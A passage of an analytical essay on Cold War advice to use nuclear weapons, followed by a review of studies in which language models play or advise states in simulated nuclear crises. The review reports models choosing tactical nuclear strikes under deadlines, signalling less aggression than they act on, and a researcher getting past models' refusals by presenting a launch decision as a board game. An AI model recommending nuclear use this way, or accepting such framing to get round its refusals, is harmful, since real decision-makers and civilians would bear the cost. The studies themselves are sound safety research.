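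Accident explains four of the thirteen outcomes and contributed to five more. In April 1951, 1953 and 1955, the president had already accepted nuclear use under certain conditions, but those conditions did not arise. Some labels are debatable. In 1954, for example, Ridgway's staff did its job, but the army also had a budget to protect.

### Are soldiers more aggressive?

In *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1991), the political scientist Richard Betts examined twenty American decisions about whether to intervene abroad and ten about whether to escalate, including decisions on Korea, Berlin, Cuba and Vietnam. A reviewer in *Foreign Affairs* credited the book with disproving the common belief that professional officers are more aggressive than civilian leaders in advocating force. Scholars usually summarize its findings more narrowly, saying that officers were no keener than civilians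 to enter a war but tended to want more force, and sooner, once American forces were fighting.

Gelpi and Feaver (2002), in *Speak softly and carry a big stick?*, found a similar pattern over a much longer period. They compared the number of veterans in the US executive branch and Congress from 1816 to 1992 with the country's militarized disputes, confrontations in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. When more veterans held office, the United States was less likely to start a dispute, but it used more force in those it started. Veterans are not serving officers, though other research has found that their opinions are closer to officers' opinions than to those of civilians who never served.

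The Joint Chiefs' advice on Korea in May 1953 and General Decker's advice on Laos in 1961 both followed this pattern. Officers who think this way will screen out many small wars, which also removes many occasions for nuclear use. But once a war has begun, the same officers may recommend using nuclear weapons.

Other countries' records seem to contradict the American one. *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?* (Sechser 2004) was the first statistical test of whether officers are more cautious than civilian leaders in crises. It found that states under military government were significantly more likely to start militarized conflicts than states under civilian control.

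The findings fit together if American officers are cautious partly because civilians supervise them. *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone Than Statesmen?* raises the possibility that officers have strong incentives to promote the use of force, but hold back where civilian leaders can punish them if it fails. An officer who runs the government has no civilian supervisor. If this is right, civilian control may have prevented some nuclear recommendations without any civilian having to refuse one. It would fit with Bradley in 1953 and Ridgway in 1954 both wanting to keep the Chiefs out of politics. But Ridgway also had military objections to an air strike at Dien Bien Phu, and he would probably have opposed it under any form of government.

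*Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?* (Kim, 2016) offers another explanation of why military governments fight more: disputed borders cause fighting, and they also lead countries to build large armies, which are better placed to take power. When Kim took territorial rivalries into account, the link between military rule and starting disputes disappeared. The most belligerent governments were civilian dictatorships dominated by one person, and the most peaceful were monarchies. Kim's result weakens Sechser's conclusion but doesn't refute it, because Kim compared military dictatorships with civilian ones, while Sechser compared military governments with civilian-controlled states in general. *Civil-Military Relations and Heterogeneity in Foreign Military Force* (2026) still describes the cross-national findings as mixed.

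In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024) examined in much more detail what American advisers said, using records of 2,685 meetings between presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They could not survey the 1,134 participants, so they estimated from biography how hawkish each one was, meaning how ready to favor force. They based these estimates on Cold War surveys of similar officials, which showed how hawkishness varied with military service, education, party and other personal characteristics.

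By this measure, chairmen of the Joint Chiefs were generally more hawkish than secretaries of state. An adviser at the 80th percentile of hawkishness was 72 percent more likely than one at the 20th to recommend coercion or conflict. When hawks dominated a discussion, presidents made more hostile decisions toward adversaries, even after the researchers accounted for the president's own views.

This is the best evidence that officers lean toward force, but it is hard to apply to nuclear weapons. The researchers' 1954 scores were 0.72 for Radford and 0.38 for Eisenhower, on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet a year earlier, Eisenhower had been more interested in using atomic bombs in Korea than his generals were, which a score based on biography cannot reflect. None of the statistical studies separated advice about nuclear weapons from advice about force in general.

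### What senior officials did in wargames

Officials also had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons in political-military wargames, in which teams played governments in an invented crisis and then explained their choices. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) used declassified records of these games to study why senior American players did not launch nuclear attacks. He concluded that they wanted to avoid nuclear retaliation, worried about their reputations, or thought conventional weapons would work better.

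Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, summarizes Pauly's records of 26 games held between 1958 and 1972. Players mentioned the fear of retaliation in twelve games, the lack of a military need in nine, and reputation in eight. They raised ethical objections in three and worried about setting a precedent in one. In five games, the fear of retaliation was the only reason they gave.

Players in two of the games doubted that nuclear weapons would be useful, and in one of these games soldiers and civilians agreed. After that game, in 1972, a player reported that no member of the team, "military and civilian alike", had seen any real role for nuclear weapons in the limited fighting they faced. The designers of the other game had tried to make small tactical weapons as attractive and safe to use as possible, but the American players still could not see how nuclear bombing would deter further attacks.

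Players know that a wargame has no real consequences. But John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who had played in some of these games, remarked during the Cuban missile crisis that the crisis showed how realistic they were. Ludvik thinks about a quarter of Pauly's decisions on how to classify the players' reasons are debatable, and he finds the scenario descriptions too brief. One scenario is listed only as a crisis in Poland. If it resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO did not intervene, it is not surprising that nobody used a nuclear weapon.

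Ludvik takes the rarity of ethical arguments as evidence that few policymakers shared a nuclear taboo, the norm that treats nuclear use as unacceptable whatever its military value, but this conclusion may be hasty. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of the games that the RAND Corporation ran in the 1950s, finds that the participants, many of whom had fled or lived through the Second World War, seldom took nuclear war lightly. As the title suggests, such people often made moral choices without talking about them in moral terms. A player who worries about looking like a warmonger assumes that other people would condemn nuclear use. The eight games in which players mentioned reputation may therefore be evidence for the taboo, as a belief about what the world would think.

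The senior players were also much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who took part in similar games in the 1960s. Their experience or responsibilities may explain the difference. Either way, polls of the general public are a poor guide to what officials would advise.

### What makes advice good?

In 1972 the political scientist Alexander George proposed multiple advocacy, in which the leader hears rival positions argued on roughly equal terms while a neutral manager keeps the process fair. He attached three conditions. The advocates must not differ too much in influence, competence, information, staff support or skill at persuasion. The president must participate enough to keep the contest fair. There must also be time for a real debate.

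The deliberations over Cuba in October 1962 came close to meeting all three conditions. Those over Korea in May 1953 fell much further short, because the secretary of state was abroad and his stand-in thought the boldest course was probably the best. A missile attack would leave only a few minutes, which is too little time for a debate. Multiple advocacy also works only with the views and facts that the advocates bring. Kennedy's two teams could not tell him about the tactical warheads in Cuba, and in 1955 none of Eisenhower's main advisers disputed what China wanted.

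In *Victims of Groupthink*, also from 1972, the psychologist Irving Janis argued that members of a close-knit group may want agreement so much that they stop weighing alternatives realistically. They overrate their own side, stereotype the enemy, keep their doubts to themselves and take silence for consent. One of his main examples of failure was the Bay of Pigs, and one of his main examples of success was the Cuban missile crisis, although many of the same people took part in both. He credited the improvement to the way Kennedy ran the group. Kennedy stayed away from some meetings so as not to steer them, let the group split into teams and brought in outsiders.

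Janis chose his examples knowing how they had ended, which makes them weak tests of his theory. The missile crisis might have gone badly despite good discussions if Khrushchev had refused to back down. It is also hard to tell groupthink from sincere agreement. To show that groupthink occurred over Taiwan in 1955, a historian would need evidence that somebody doubted the intelligence and kept quiet. American advisers did disagree in front of the president quite often. Jost and colleagues found some debate in 64 percent of a sample of 258 meetings and none in the rest.

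In a newer theory, Jost (2024, *Bureaucracies at War*) argues that leaders often start conflicts they lose because they have organized their governments in ways that cut them off from better-informed officials. Leaders do this because the arrangements that provide the best information also give officials the power to embarrass or remove them.

Mastro (2025), in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, describes Jost's three types of advisory system. In an integrated system, diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officers all advise the leader and can check one another's claims. In a siloed system, each agency reports to the leader separately and none challenges the others. In a fragmented system, the leader shuts the agencies out. Jost classified 152 countries from 1946 to 2015 and found that governments with integrated systems were more likely to achieve their aims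 in international crises. The type of system predicted success better than whether the country was a democracy.

Two crises allow a comparison of Mao's decisions before and after the Cultural Revolution. In ChinaTalk's interview *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, Jost recounts that in 1962 Mao feared an invasion from Taiwan. The foreign ministry guessed that the United States was not behind it and got confirmation through the two countries' ambassadors in Warsaw, and Mao held back. By 1969 the Cultural Revolution had wrecked the links between Mao and the ministries. He ordered an ambush on the Soviet border to deter an attack that Moscow does not appear to have been planning. The Soviets escalated, and by the fall they were making veiled nuclear threats.

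Jost adds that officials under a leader like this stop trying to find out what is true and concentrate on what the leader already thinks. If they can't find anything to confirm that view, they write reports so bland that no outcome could prove them wrong. The leader could discount the flattery, but most people enjoy being told they are right.

His American cases fit some of the nuclear record. He credits Eisenhower's well-organized National Security Council with the handling of the 1958 Taiwan crisis, and blames Johnson's reliance on small Tuesday lunches for bad decisions in Vietnam. Fracture Jaw looks like a product of Johnson's looser system, because a theatre commander approved a nuclear plan that the president's adviser may not have known existed. But Eisenhower's Council was just as well organized in 1955, when he and his advisers misjudged China together. That case fits Mastro's objection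 that the theory assumes officials already have good information and leaders need only ask for it. She argues that officials may be just as uncertain as leaders, and that leaders often ignore accurate reports that conflict with their beliefs.

Jost also measures whether a government got what it wanted, which is different from avoiding nuclear use. An integrated system might accurately report to a president that a nuclear strike would work. Nuclear use would then depend on whether the president had another reason to refuse.

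### Taboo, retaliation, targets, restraint or luck

Tannenwald argues that the reason was a taboo against using nuclear weapons, and treats Vietnam as one of the strongest tests of this argument. The United States lost a long war to an enemy without nuclear weapons and never used its own. She contends that there were plenty of targets, including ports, bridges, railways and airfields. McGeorge Bundy later said that nuclear strikes on them might have killed fewer people than the war did, and that fear of Russian or Chinese nuclear retaliation had mattered "very little, if at all".

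McNamara's change of mind supports Tannenwald's argument. In 1961 he recommended nuclear weapons as a last resort in Laos, but in November 1964 he said he could not imagine a case in which the government would consider using them in Vietnam. Over those years he had learned about nuclear war plans, so practical worries may have changed his mind as much as moral ones.

Other evidence from the same years is harder to reconcile with a strong taboo. The Joint Chiefs told McNamara in March 1964 that nuclear attacks were far more likely than conventional ones to stop a Chinese advance. When Eisenhower advised Johnson in 1965, he described the restraint shown in Korea as a "gentlemen's agreement" that no longer had to bind the United States. George Ball, the under secretary of state and the leading opponent of the war inside the government, predicted that Americans would not put up with another frustrating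 war like Korea and that public pressure to use tactical nuclear weapons would grow, whereas the taboo argument holds that public opinion prevented their use. Tannenwald accepts that fear of a wider war with China or the Soviet Union was an important reason for restraint, but points out that officials disagreed about that risk throughout the Vietnam War.

*Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025) reviews recent research on both sides of the debate over whether moral norms limit support for using nuclear weapons. In one survey experiment, Press, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans about a hypothetical nuclear attack on al-Qaeda and found little sign that moral norms made them less willing to support it. Later surveys, including ones in Britain, France and Israel, found that people prefer conventional weapons when both would work equally well, accept nuclear weapons when those would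 work better, and become less willing to accept them as the number of civilian deaths rises. Carpenter and Montgomery repeated the al-Qaeda experiment with added questions about law and ethics, and found that norms against targeting civilians had a significant effect.

Goddard and Larkin separate two moral objections that researchers often treat as one. Some people reject nuclear weapons on principle, and others reject them because they kill so many civilians. The difference matters for small, accurate weapons. Someone who objects on principle would reject the "clean" strike on mountain passes that Nixon's staff listed in 1969, but someone who objects only to civilian deaths might accept it.

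The Korean armistice came before Eisenhower had to choose whether to use nuclear weapons. Tannenwald argues that moral considerations weighed heavily in Eisenhower's decision not to use them, but he never had to make that decision.

Fear of retaliation explains the restraint better in some years than in others. It was strong over Berlin and in Gerard Smith's advice to Dulles in 1958, and it was the most common reason for restraint in the wargames. But the Chiefs were also cautious in 1950, when this fear should have been weak because the Soviet Union could not yet reliably hit American cities.

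A shortage of good targets was a large part of what stopped the recommendations at Dien Bien Phu and in the Gulf, and Bradley raised the same problem in Korea. This explanation is weaker for Vietnam, where Tannenwald lists targets. A military objection can also depend on the target. General Hull's objection in 1953, for example, did not apply to targets outside Korea.

Costlow (2024), in *Tailoring Deterrence by Studying Restraints at the Nuclear Brink*, lists further reasons why a leader might not use nuclear weapons against a country that has none. Other states might impose severe sanctions, nuclear use might look like weakness, especially if it failed, and it might be out of proportion to the war's stakes. The last reason fits Laos and the offshore islands near Taiwan, which Eisenhower thought had no strategic value.

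In six of the thirteen episodes (April 1951, 1953, 1955, 1958, Laos and Berlin), the other side held back or settled before an American president had to make the final choice. The records on the Taiwan crises and the end of the Korean War make it doubtful that American threats deterred the other side.

Luck also played a large part. Weiner (2023) points out that people usually tell the history of nuclear close calls as if cooler heads and technical safeguards were bound to prevail. Weiner offers an alternative from the scholar Benoît Pelopidas, that the close calls ended well by coincidence. Safeguards and luck can both matter in the same crisis. In 1958 Eisenhower's order to begin with conventional weapons was a deliberate safeguard, but it was enough only because China did not invade. The mistaken tip of 1968 was closer to pure luck.

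No single explanation covers the thirteen episodes. The nuclear taboo is a more convincing explanation for the Johnson years than for the early 1950s, when Eisenhower and Dulles talked about getting rid of it. Practical objections and the enemy's choices explain most of the earlier cases.

### How much can ten cases prove?

Nobody formally advised nuclear use in three of the thirteen episodes. The 1968 episode was a contingency plan, the 1969–72 episode consisted of ideas from the president and his staff, and the 1990 episode was a question. The other ten involved advice or a direct proposal to use nuclear weapons, and none led to their use.

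Suppose that each case had the same chance, *p*, of ending in nuclear use, and that no case affected any other. The chance of getting through all ten without nuclear use is then (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>. Statisticians commonly treat a value of *p* as compatible with the evidence if it would produce a run this clean at least 5 percent of the time. The highest such value is

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/10</sup> ≈ 0.26.

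Ten cases without nuclear use are therefore compatible, at the 95 percent level, with a chance of nuclear use in each case anywhere from close to zero to 26 percent. If the chance had been 10 percent, all ten cases would still have ended without nuclear use about 35 percent of the time. Lowering the upper limit to 1 percent would take about 300 cases, all without nuclear use.

The chance differed from case to case. If the cases were independent, the 26 percent limit applies to their average, so the chance in one crisis could have been far higher if it was close to zero in most of the others.

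In the ChinaTalk interview, Jost makes the related point that a leader can make a bad decision and escape the consequences, so historians should judge decisions by the pattern over time and not by one outcome. A risk with a 5 percent chance of disaster usually turns out fine, but a leader who takes it ten times has about a 40 percent chance of at least one disaster.

The assumption of independence is doubtful. Eisenhower was president in four of the ten cases, and Truman and Kennedy in two each. Counting Khrushchev and Meir, that makes five leaders. If the outcome depended mainly on the leader's character, there were only five trials, and the upper limit rises to about 45 percent. Earlier cases also influenced later ones. Each time a president did not use the bomb, the next one had a stronger precedent for doing the same, which would make later cases safer. But a president who believed that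 threats had worked in Korea, as Nixon did, might have drawn a more dangerous lesson.

The choice of cases also affects the answer. Starting the count after August 1945 leaves out the only time a government used nuclear weapons. Adding Hiroshima and Nagasaki as a single case makes the record one use in eleven cases and the upper limit about 36 percent. There are reasons to leave them out, since no other country had the bomb then and nobody had seen what it did to a city, but doing so partly determines the result.

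Eight of the ten cases are American, largely because American archives are open. The Soviet, Chinese, Indian and Pakistani governments may have received similar advice that remains secret, and even in Washington, Powell had his study destroyed. Because a government could hardly hide a nuclear strike, the missing cases must almost all have ended without nuclear use, and including them would lower the estimated risk.

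Survival biases the record in the other direction. If the crisis over Berlin or Cuba had become a general nuclear war, there might be few historians or archives left. Anyone able to study those two crises was therefore likely to find that they had ended peacefully, however dangerous they were. This bias matters much less for Indochina in 1954, because historians and most of the documents would probably have survived a few bombs on the hills around Dien Bien Phu.

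## What do language models recommend in simulated nuclear crises?

There are only about ten historical cases in which someone advised a leader to use nuclear weapons, but researchers can present an invented crisis to a language model thousands of times, changing one detail at a time. The answers indicate what advice a staff officer might get from a model and how much that advice depends on how the officer asks, though they reveal little about what a president would do.

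Two studies from 2024 began this work. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Schneider and colleagues (2024) ran wargames in which models played nations. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended toward arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, the most escalatory model was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favors the kind they prefer. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' choices shifted when the scenario changed, according to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and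 colleagues, 2026).

### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear states in a simulation. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two states resemble the United States under Kennedy and the Soviet Union under Khrushchev. Alpha has far more warheads and a young, Harvard-educated president who worries about looking weak. Beta has far more army divisions and an unpredictable premier of humble origins.

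On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal of its intentions and, privately, the action it would actually take. Both sides moved simultaneously, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centers. The models saw only descriptions of the options, not the values Payne had assigned to them, which ran from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, with 450 for a first tactical nuclear strike.

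Each turn, the side that acted more forcefully gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A lead of five points won the game outright, and in games with a deadline, the side ahead at the end won. Choices at the nuclear levels carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident, which raised the action by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew about it.

Payne measured deception by recording signals and actions separately. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time. At higher levels, 60 to 70 percent of its actions were more aggressive than it had signaled. But asking for signals and actions separately encouraged bluffing, and the bluffs targeted an opponent, so they are weak evidence about whether a model would mislead the official it was working for.

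### What the 95 percent measures

News reports and the university's press release gave the main result as 95 percent but differed on what the figure measured. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* gave it as the share of games in which at least one model used a tactical nuclear weapon (20 of 21). The headline of King's College London's release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applied it to nuclear signaling, but Payne's statement in the release applied it to tactical nuclear use. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* used both meanings in its opening paragraphs.

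The paper contains both figures, and both can be right. Each model made 14 appearances, counting its game against itself twice, for a total of 42. Payne's percentages for each model imply that 41 of these appearances included nuclear signaling, so both sides signaled in 20 of the 21 games. They also imply that 32 appearances reached the level of tactical use, which is compatible with at least one side reaching it in 20 games. The game without tactical use must be GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond signaling in 40 turns.

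"Tactical use" is broader than it sounds, because it covers every action with a value of 450 or more. Two of the steps above that line are threats, one to destroy major cities and the other to launch a strategic strike after a last warning. The count also includes actions whose value an accident had raised. The finding is therefore that in 20 of 21 games, at least one side took an action, by choice or by accident, that ranked at or above a tactical nuclear strike.

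The figure is also a count of games, and each game could include dozens of choices. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that even the most aggressive model took actions at this level no more than 11 percent of the time. The essay also counts 46 accidents and objects that Payne's totals include them as the models' own behavior. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, but only Gemini chose it. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one and several tactical strikes in the other, and accidents turned both into attacks on cities.

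The objection is sound for all-out war, where accidents account for two of the three cases. It weakens the finding about tactical weapons much less. In the second accidental case, GPT-5.2 had already decided on multiple nuclear strikes before the accident rule applied.

### Deadlines and concessions

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of its eight games with deadlines. It reached the tactical level in one of its six appearances in open-ended games, including the game against itself, and in every game with a deadline. Claude, by contrast, won all six of its open-ended games and two of its six games with deadlines.

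In one game, the models competed for mineral deposits, and whichever held more territory on turn 15 would get all of them. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, chose a tactical nuclear strike, and won. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

The deadline may not explain all of the change. The games with deadlines used different scenarios, and in two of the four the model was told that an enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack or overthrow its government. Payne accepts that the design cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario. He reports that GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in the imminent-attack scenario when the deadline was not enforced, which suggests that time pressure mattered. But the samples are small, at four and eight games.

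The deadlines in Payne's simulation also differed from real ones because the models could not abandon them. The program ended the game on a set turn and declared a winner. Khrushchev, by contrast, dropped his deadline over Berlin in 1961, and Nixon canceled the attack he had planned to follow his ultimatum of November 1969.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, from a symbolic concession to surrender. On 45 occasions, about 7 percent of all choices, a model did return all its forces to their pre-crisis positions. That is a kind of withdrawal, so Payne's conclusion that no model chose accommodation or withdrawal, even when it was losing, is slightly too strong. The rules gave models little reason to concede, because a model that made a softer move than its opponent lost territory. Models also had no option to exchange concessions, as Kennedy and Khrushchev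 did over the missiles in Cuba and Turkey, and could at most suggest a trade in their public statements.

Nuclear threats seldom made the other side back down. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that opponents de-escalated 25 percent of the time after an enemy used nuclear weapons, but in the paper that figure covers every action at the nuclear levels, including mere signals. For actions at or above the tactical level, the paper gives 18 percent in one place and 14 percent (4 of 28 cases) in another.

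### The same question, asked five times

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, and Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, instead asked models to recommend a course of action in a single decision, with no opponent and no score. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 concerned escalation and the rest arms control, stopping other countries' nuclear programs, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The team turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country had to decide and adding sentences to the text. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses.

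In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, or it could recommend threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers recommending either nuclear option ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended only a threat. Each model recommended using nuclear force in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude never recommended it.

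Caution about escalation did not always extend to other subjects. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it advised against cooperating on arms control more often than five of the other seven. Gemini had the highest rates of recommending both no escalation (58 percent) and nuclear use (1.9 percent). Almost every response advised against building nuclear weapons.

The models often gave inconsistent answers to the same prompt. All five of a model's answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. On 24 percent of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Such prompts produced 78 percent of DeepSeek's nuclear answers, so a count of those answers reflects its inconsistency as much as any settled preference.

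Some of this variation comes from the test's design. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time and set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, fairly high. But ordinary users also get somewhat random answers. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear option one time in five when asked a certain question. An officer who asks once will probably not see that recommendation, but one who asks five times has about a 67 percent chance of seeing it at least once, and could pass on only that answer.

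Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

### Which country is deciding, and how the question is put

The models recommended a nuclear option far more often for some countries than for others, even though the rest of the scenario text was identical. They did so in 31 percent of answers when the scenario named North Korea as the state making the decision, 20 percent for Pakistan, and about 10 percent for the United States, the lowest rate. Seven of the eight models gave their highest rate for North Korea. The exception was Claude, which recommended a nuclear option more often for France and Pakistan than for North Korea.

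Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some of it may reflect real policy. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a sample of answers the researchers read closely, a quarter of those for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. A good adviser would take such differences into account. But the models may also have learned countries' reputations from English-language writing, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

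The pattern may not hold for other questions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes an earlier test of foreign-policy choices in which seven models acted most aggressively when they played the United States or Britain. In the nuclear scenarios, the United States ranked lowest.

To test framing, Jensen and colleagues gave each escalation prompt in three versions: one with no added text, one adding that the state's survival was in danger and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, and one doing the same with a tactical strike. The strategic version raised the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, and had no significant effect on the other five models. The tactical version significantly affected only DeepSeek. The models' answers hardly differed between the two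 kinds of strike, although a human planner would treat them as very different decisions.

These effects are much smaller than the change Payne saw in GPT-5.2 as a deadline approached. A model warned about national survival could still recommend anything and wasn't penalized for restraint, but under the rules of Payne's game, restraint on the last turn meant defeat.

### Asking in Japanese

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models act as strategic adviser to a state competing with a neighbor for a resource. Only the adviser's state had nuclear weapons. Nine rounds of rising tension had already taken place, and the model chose only in the last round, on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 meant a nuclear launch. According to the prompt, the leadership expected to win and there would be no retaliation. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics.

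Touchent varied how badly the state needed the strike by describing it as losing, level with its neighbor, or so far ahead that it would win anyway. Each model answered 30 times per situation in each of four languages. With English prompts, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 recommended a launch every time, even when the state was winning. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended one 90 percent of the time when the state was losing, but never when it was level or winning.

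Japanese prompts sharply reduced the launch rate for some models. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 93 percent of the time in English and 17 percent in Japanese. When their side was winning, Claude Sonnet's rate fell from 40 percent in English to zero in Japanese, and Gemini Pro 3.1's fell from 53 percent to 13 percent. But when its side was losing, Claude Sonnet still launched 90 percent of the time in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in nearly every condition, regardless of language.

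In a second experiment, the language of the reasoning had a larger effect than the language of the question. Touchent told Claude Sonnet to do all its reasoning in a particular language, again with its side winning. When the question was in English, the model launched 93 percent of the time if it reasoned in English and 37 percent if it reasoned in Japanese. When the question was in Japanese and the reasoning was in English, it launched 80 percent of the time.

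In the same experiment, Claude Sonnet launched 40 percent of the time on the same English question without the instruction to reason in English. Adding that instruction, which seemed to ask only for careful analysis, more than doubled the rate.

Touchent suggests that Japanese vocabulary carries the memory of the atomic bombings. Japanese has a family of words, with no English equivalent, for things that survived them, such as pianos and streetcars. This explanation is speculative, since no model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki, and Claude Sonnet's launches also fell to zero in French when its side was winning. In every language, answers that used moral terms tended to be more restrained. When its side was ahead in the English runs, Claude Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 answers that used moral terms and in 11 of the 17 that did not. The decision not to launch may have led to the moral language,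 rather than the reverse.

### Can a user ask for restraint?

Elbaum and Panter tested whether officials with no technical training could make a model less aggressive. They rebuilt the 2024 wargame by Rivera and colleagues with one small model, Mistral-7B, which played eight nations over 14 simulated days. Each nation chose from 27 actions, scored for escalation from −2, for steps such as opening peace talks, to 60, for nuclear use. The researchers ran the game ten times for each change they made.

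With ordinary instructions, nations averaged a score of 6.37. Asking the model to write down how it would balance its objectives against the risk of an unwanted response cut the average by 28 percent, to 4.61. Asking it to write about ways to de-escalate cut the average by 57 percent, to 2.76, and ended nuclear use. Lowering the temperature to almost zero, which makes answers more predictable, cut the score by 48 percent. Giving the model a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8 percent.

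Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results do show that changing the wording of instructions is an easy and effective way to control a model's behavior, at least for the model they tested. They chose it as a hard test because it was small and had little safety training, but a small model may follow such instructions more readily than a large one. The game also began from a neutral situation, without the pressure of a war or a deadline, and even with the best instructions the nations ended it more hostile than they had started. The researchers did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims.

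If 50 words of instructions can make a model more cautious, a different 50 words can probably make it less cautious, and the person writing them may want a strike. When Dwight Eisenhower raised the use of atomic weapons with his advisers in 1953, some of them pushed back. A model that follows its instructions closely would be less likely to object.

### What the experiments say about an adviser

All three of the 2026 studies included GPT-5.2. It recommended a launch in at least 93 percent of Touchent's runs in every situation and language. In Payne's open-ended games, it rarely went as far as a tactical strike, but in games with a deadline it always went at least that far. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, it recommended nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time. Each figure describes how the model responded to one study's rules, so none of them alone measures how dangerous it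 is.

One difference between the studies is the role they gave the models. In Payne (2026), *Shall we play a game?*, models played leaders with assigned personalities, while the other two studies asked for a recommendation. Gemini's erratic play, which Payne compares to Nixon's madman theory, seems less spontaneous given that the profile of Beta's leader called him unpredictable and described his style as "intuitive with bravado". A model that isn't playing such a character might give calmer advice, but none of these experiments tested the same model in the same crisis as both leader and adviser, so the size of any difference is unknown. Payne argues that models are still worth studying as leaders because, although nobody is giving a chatbot the launch codes, models are starting to support human strategists.

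Payne and Touchent also rewarded winning. In Touchent's prompt, a launch guaranteed victory at no risk, which has not been true of any proposal since 1945. In Payne's game, nuclear combat damaged both sides' forces, but the score was based on territory and deaths did not lower it. One of the scenarios included the words "success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, allies would desert a leader who backed down. In several of the historical cases, allied governments instead discouraged escalation. Britain urged restraint over Korea and refused to join a war in Indochina, and Eisenhower feared what nuclear use would do to NATO. Telling a model that its allies want firmness removes one of the main reasons real leaders had for holding back.

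Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. The launch rates therefore apply to models that had already accepted the exercise as a game. Refusal would be a kind of screening, but a weak one if presenting the decision as a game is enough to get around it.

Fixed menus leave out much of what advisers do, such as asking for more information, consulting allies or sounding out the enemy in private. To see how much this mattered, Jensen and colleagues reran some prompts with "None of the above" as an option. Models chose it in 19 percent of the escalation answers and 39 percent of the others. Most of their alternatives resembled an option already on the list, often with conditions attached. Of the 40 alternatives, 12 differed from the model's usual answer, and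 8 of those leaned toward restraint or cooperation. The menus therefore probably made the models look only slightly more forceful than they would have in free text.

There is little human data to compare with the models' answers. Jensen and colleagues have no expert answers, so it is unclear whether 8 or 23 percent is high, or whether experts would agree with themselves more than 43 percent of the time. Payne did not run the game with people. The senior officials who held back in Cold War wargames played different scenarios, in which they had no territory score to protect.

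Panda and Reddie (2026) have a more basic objection to comparing the two. They argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that wargames exist to study human judgment, and that games between models produce data only about models. This is a good reason not to use Payne's results to predict how Washington and Moscow would behave. But the results are still relevant to what a model would contribute to a staff paper, because that depends on the model's own habits.

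They also suggest that these habits may come from the text the models were trained on. The best-known books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts for private meetings. A model's public training texts would therefore contain far more of the threats than of the doubts. The declassified record supports this description of the sources, since the Joint Chiefs' hesitation over Korea and the army staff's objections to bombing Dien Bien Phu stayed secret for years.

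Training on human feedback may instead make models less willing to escalate. Payne suspects that it made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate until it faced a deadline, and the 2024 finding about the model without such training is consistent with this. Neither explanation has been tested directly. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game between AI players in a border dispute, and argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation.

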